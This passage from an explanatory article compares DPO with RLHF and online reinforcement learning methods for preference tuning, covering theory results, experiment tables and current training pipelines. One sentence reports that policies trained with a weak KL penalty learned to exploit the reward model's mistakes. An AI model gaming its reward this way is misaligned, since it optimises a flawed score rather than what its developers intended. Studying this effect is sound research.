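AuxDPO also had a clear lead when the team trained only the last block of the network or a small set of added parameters. This fits the theory, since a policy with fewer adjustable parameters can express fewer rewards. But the experiments include no RLHF baseline, so they don't show how much of the gap between DPO and RLHF AuxDPO closes.

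### Which method wins, in theory

A reward model can be misspecified too. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare the methods in all four cases, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They score policies by average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
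| Policy can represent the optimum | Tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy can't | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

Collecting new preference pairs during training, as online DPO does, doesn't fix every fault of DPO. If the reward model and the policy are both misspecified but can express the same rewards, DPO and RLHF perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. But if only the policy is too limited, online DPO can still do worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's.

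Shi and colleagues argue that policies are more likely to be misspecified than reward models of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy has to choose each token before the rest exists, so the probability it gives a token must reflect how good the responses that continue from it are likely to be. This depends on the reference model as well as the reward, so the policy has a more complicated function to learn. InstructGPT's developers, for instance, could use a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

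The more complicated target can also require more labels. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n labels, the best reward estimator's error scales as k ln(d)/n, while DPO's scales as d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k ln(d) is about 345 and d is 1,000, so RLHF would need roughly a third as many labels as DPO, ignoring constants. But the best estimator has to search over small sets of features, which is impractical when there are many. The guarantee for a practical estimator is weaker and doesn't establish an advantage over DPO at the sample sizes for which they prove DPO's d/n rate.

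Their experiments used GPT-2-large and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, RLHF did better than DPO. When they gave RLHF a weak reward model, with only its last block and output layer trained, DPO did better. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards when data was scarce.

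In the original film-review experiment, DPO beat PPO even when PPO had direct access to the true reward, so PPO must have optimised that reward poorly. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win to a weak reward model, but that can't be the whole explanation. They cite larger 2024 studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues, in which RLHF with a perfect or good reward signal beat DPO.

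### Why a reward model can help without new information

Swamy and colleagues tested their equivalence theorem on Reddit summaries with Pythia models. They trained the policy and the reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The offline and online versions used the DPO loss with the same settings, so only the training pairs differed.

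Online training did clearly better, with GPT-4o as the judge. It even improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, although the reward model was trained on the same human labels. A second pass of ordinary DPO didn't explain the gap. Extra prompts didn't explain it either, since nearly tripling the number used for online training hardly improved the results.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging is easier than writing. They compare it to a maze, where you can check a route by confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to follow one you have to know which way to turn at every junction. If a simple reward explains the labels, a reward model can learn it from relatively few pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies.

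Several results support this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models as large as the policy. An ordinary reward model also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than one built from the policy's token probabilities, and adding DPO's reference model reduced accuracy further. Swamy and colleagues present the explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, and they tested it mainly on one task.

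### Recent comparisons

He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO and four reinforcement learning methods: PPO, GRPO, and two methods similar to GRPO (RLOO and DAPO). GPT-5.2 compared each model's responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model.

| Method | Win rate after training on Anthropic dialogues | Standard deviation over three runs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate after training on UltraFeedback, corrected for length |
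|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 0.5 | 68.7% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 3.0 | 72.8% |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 1.2 | 70.6% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 1.9 | 73.3% |
| DAPO | 82.8% | 1.0 | 68.5% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 0.8 | 77.9% |

DPO roughly tied with the best reinforcement learning method on the dialogues but trailed three of the four on AlpacaEval 2. A more detailed comparison with GRPO on the dialogues shows that the better method can depend on the amount of training. While both models were still close to the reference model, DPO had the higher win rate at the same divergence. With more training, GRPO's win rate kept rising over the range tested, while DPO's fell even as its accuracy on held-out pairs improved.

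When the team weakened the penalty in reinforcement learning, the policies moved further from the reference model, and their implicit rewards eventually disagreed with held-out human labels more often than they agreed. The policies had partly learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Ultra-DPO, the team's own method, keeps the DPO loss on human labels and adds a term for new responses that the policy generates. The added term scores these responses with the policy's implicit reward, so Ultra-DPO needs no separate reward model. It makes a response more likely if that response has already gained probability relative to the reference model. With half of the human labels, Ultra-DPO beat every other method trained on all of them. The added term can amplify errors, and the win rate fell when the penalty on it was close to zero.

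In mathematics, how DPO ranks against online methods depends heavily on the model and the test. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), DPO scored 94.2% on GSM8K and online GRPO scored 93.7%, but the starting model already scored 94.0%, so there was little room to improve. On the harder AIME 2026 competition, GRPO scored 20.0% and DPO scored 13.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

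The results of Li's comparison also depend on model size. An online method beat DPO on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but DPO was slightly ahead with 0.5 billion parameters, 34.0% to 32.5%. Li ran no online method on the larger models, but the ranking of offline methods changed there too. Imitation beat DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but lost to it by 7.4 points at 7 billion. A result from a small model is therefore weak evidence about which method to use on a large one.

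DPO can also outperform GRPO when the task is to choose between whole plans. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a language model to write plans for another system to carry out. The success rate was 21% with DPO and 18% with GRPO.

### What developers use now

According to Swamy and colleagues, the developers of the most capable models almost always train a reward model and then use online reinforcement learning. But Llama 3, one of the models they cite, also used DPO, so developers can combine the approaches.

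Many current recipes follow preference tuning with a further stage of reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training language models, lists the stages as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning with RLHF or DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last stage, a program checks the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

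*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained in this order. The final stage used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs supplied some of the rewards, and a language model judged other responses. In the preference stage before it, the team tuned the number of pairs because stopping early gave better results. They also read samples from each saved version of the model instead of relying only on test scores. Both precautions make sense because DPO's loss can keep improving while the model's responses get worse.

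The answers in preference pairs often come from models. *What Broke & Why* describes pairs of the model's own answers, where a human preferred one to the other. The Llama 3 and Qwen2 teams selected pairs with a clear difference in quality.

*Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) names GRPO as the most common algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage. Verifiable rewards avoid several of the faults that DPO and RLHF share. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who judges it, and no labeller has to weigh correctness against style. But a program that checks only the final answer doesn't measure anything else about the response, including whether the explanation is clear or safe.

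The source of the labels and the choice of algorithm are separate decisions, so DPO can use verifiable rewards. In the mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, a program labelled the pairs, and online DPO did about as well as GRPO.

Most open-ended requests have no answer that a program can check. A judge model can instead score each response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses rubrics for such tasks, while *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) uses reference answers to reward open-ended writing. A rubric records criteria that a preference label doesn't, so a developer can see that a response scored well on helpfulness and badly on safety. But someone still has to combine the scores into one reward, and the judge can make systematic mistakes.

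### The case for DPO

DPO's main practical advantage is still that it needs less computing power than reinforcement learning. In Li's study, a DPO run used one Nvidia H100 processor and a reinforcement learning run used two. The advantage has shrunk since 2023 because newer reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO and RLOO don't need PPO's critic, as Liu and colleagues note. These methods still have to generate and score responses.

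DPO can also be more predictable. In the comparison by He and colleagues, its win rate on the dialogues varied less between runs than any reinforcement learning method's, and PPO's standard deviation was about six times as large. Li tested three versions of GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only one beat DPO's 49.1%. After one pass through the data, another had risen from the starting model's 31.2% to 39.6%, and the third had fallen to 5.2%.

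An external reward model can also make online training less reliable. Zhang and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks with a 9-billion-parameter model. The offline version gained about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more. They attribute the online version's results to the reward model's biases.

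Offline training isn't always stable, though. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* reports that code models can collapse during offline training too. In Li's study, DPO's score on the 3-billion-parameter model averaged only 14.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points.
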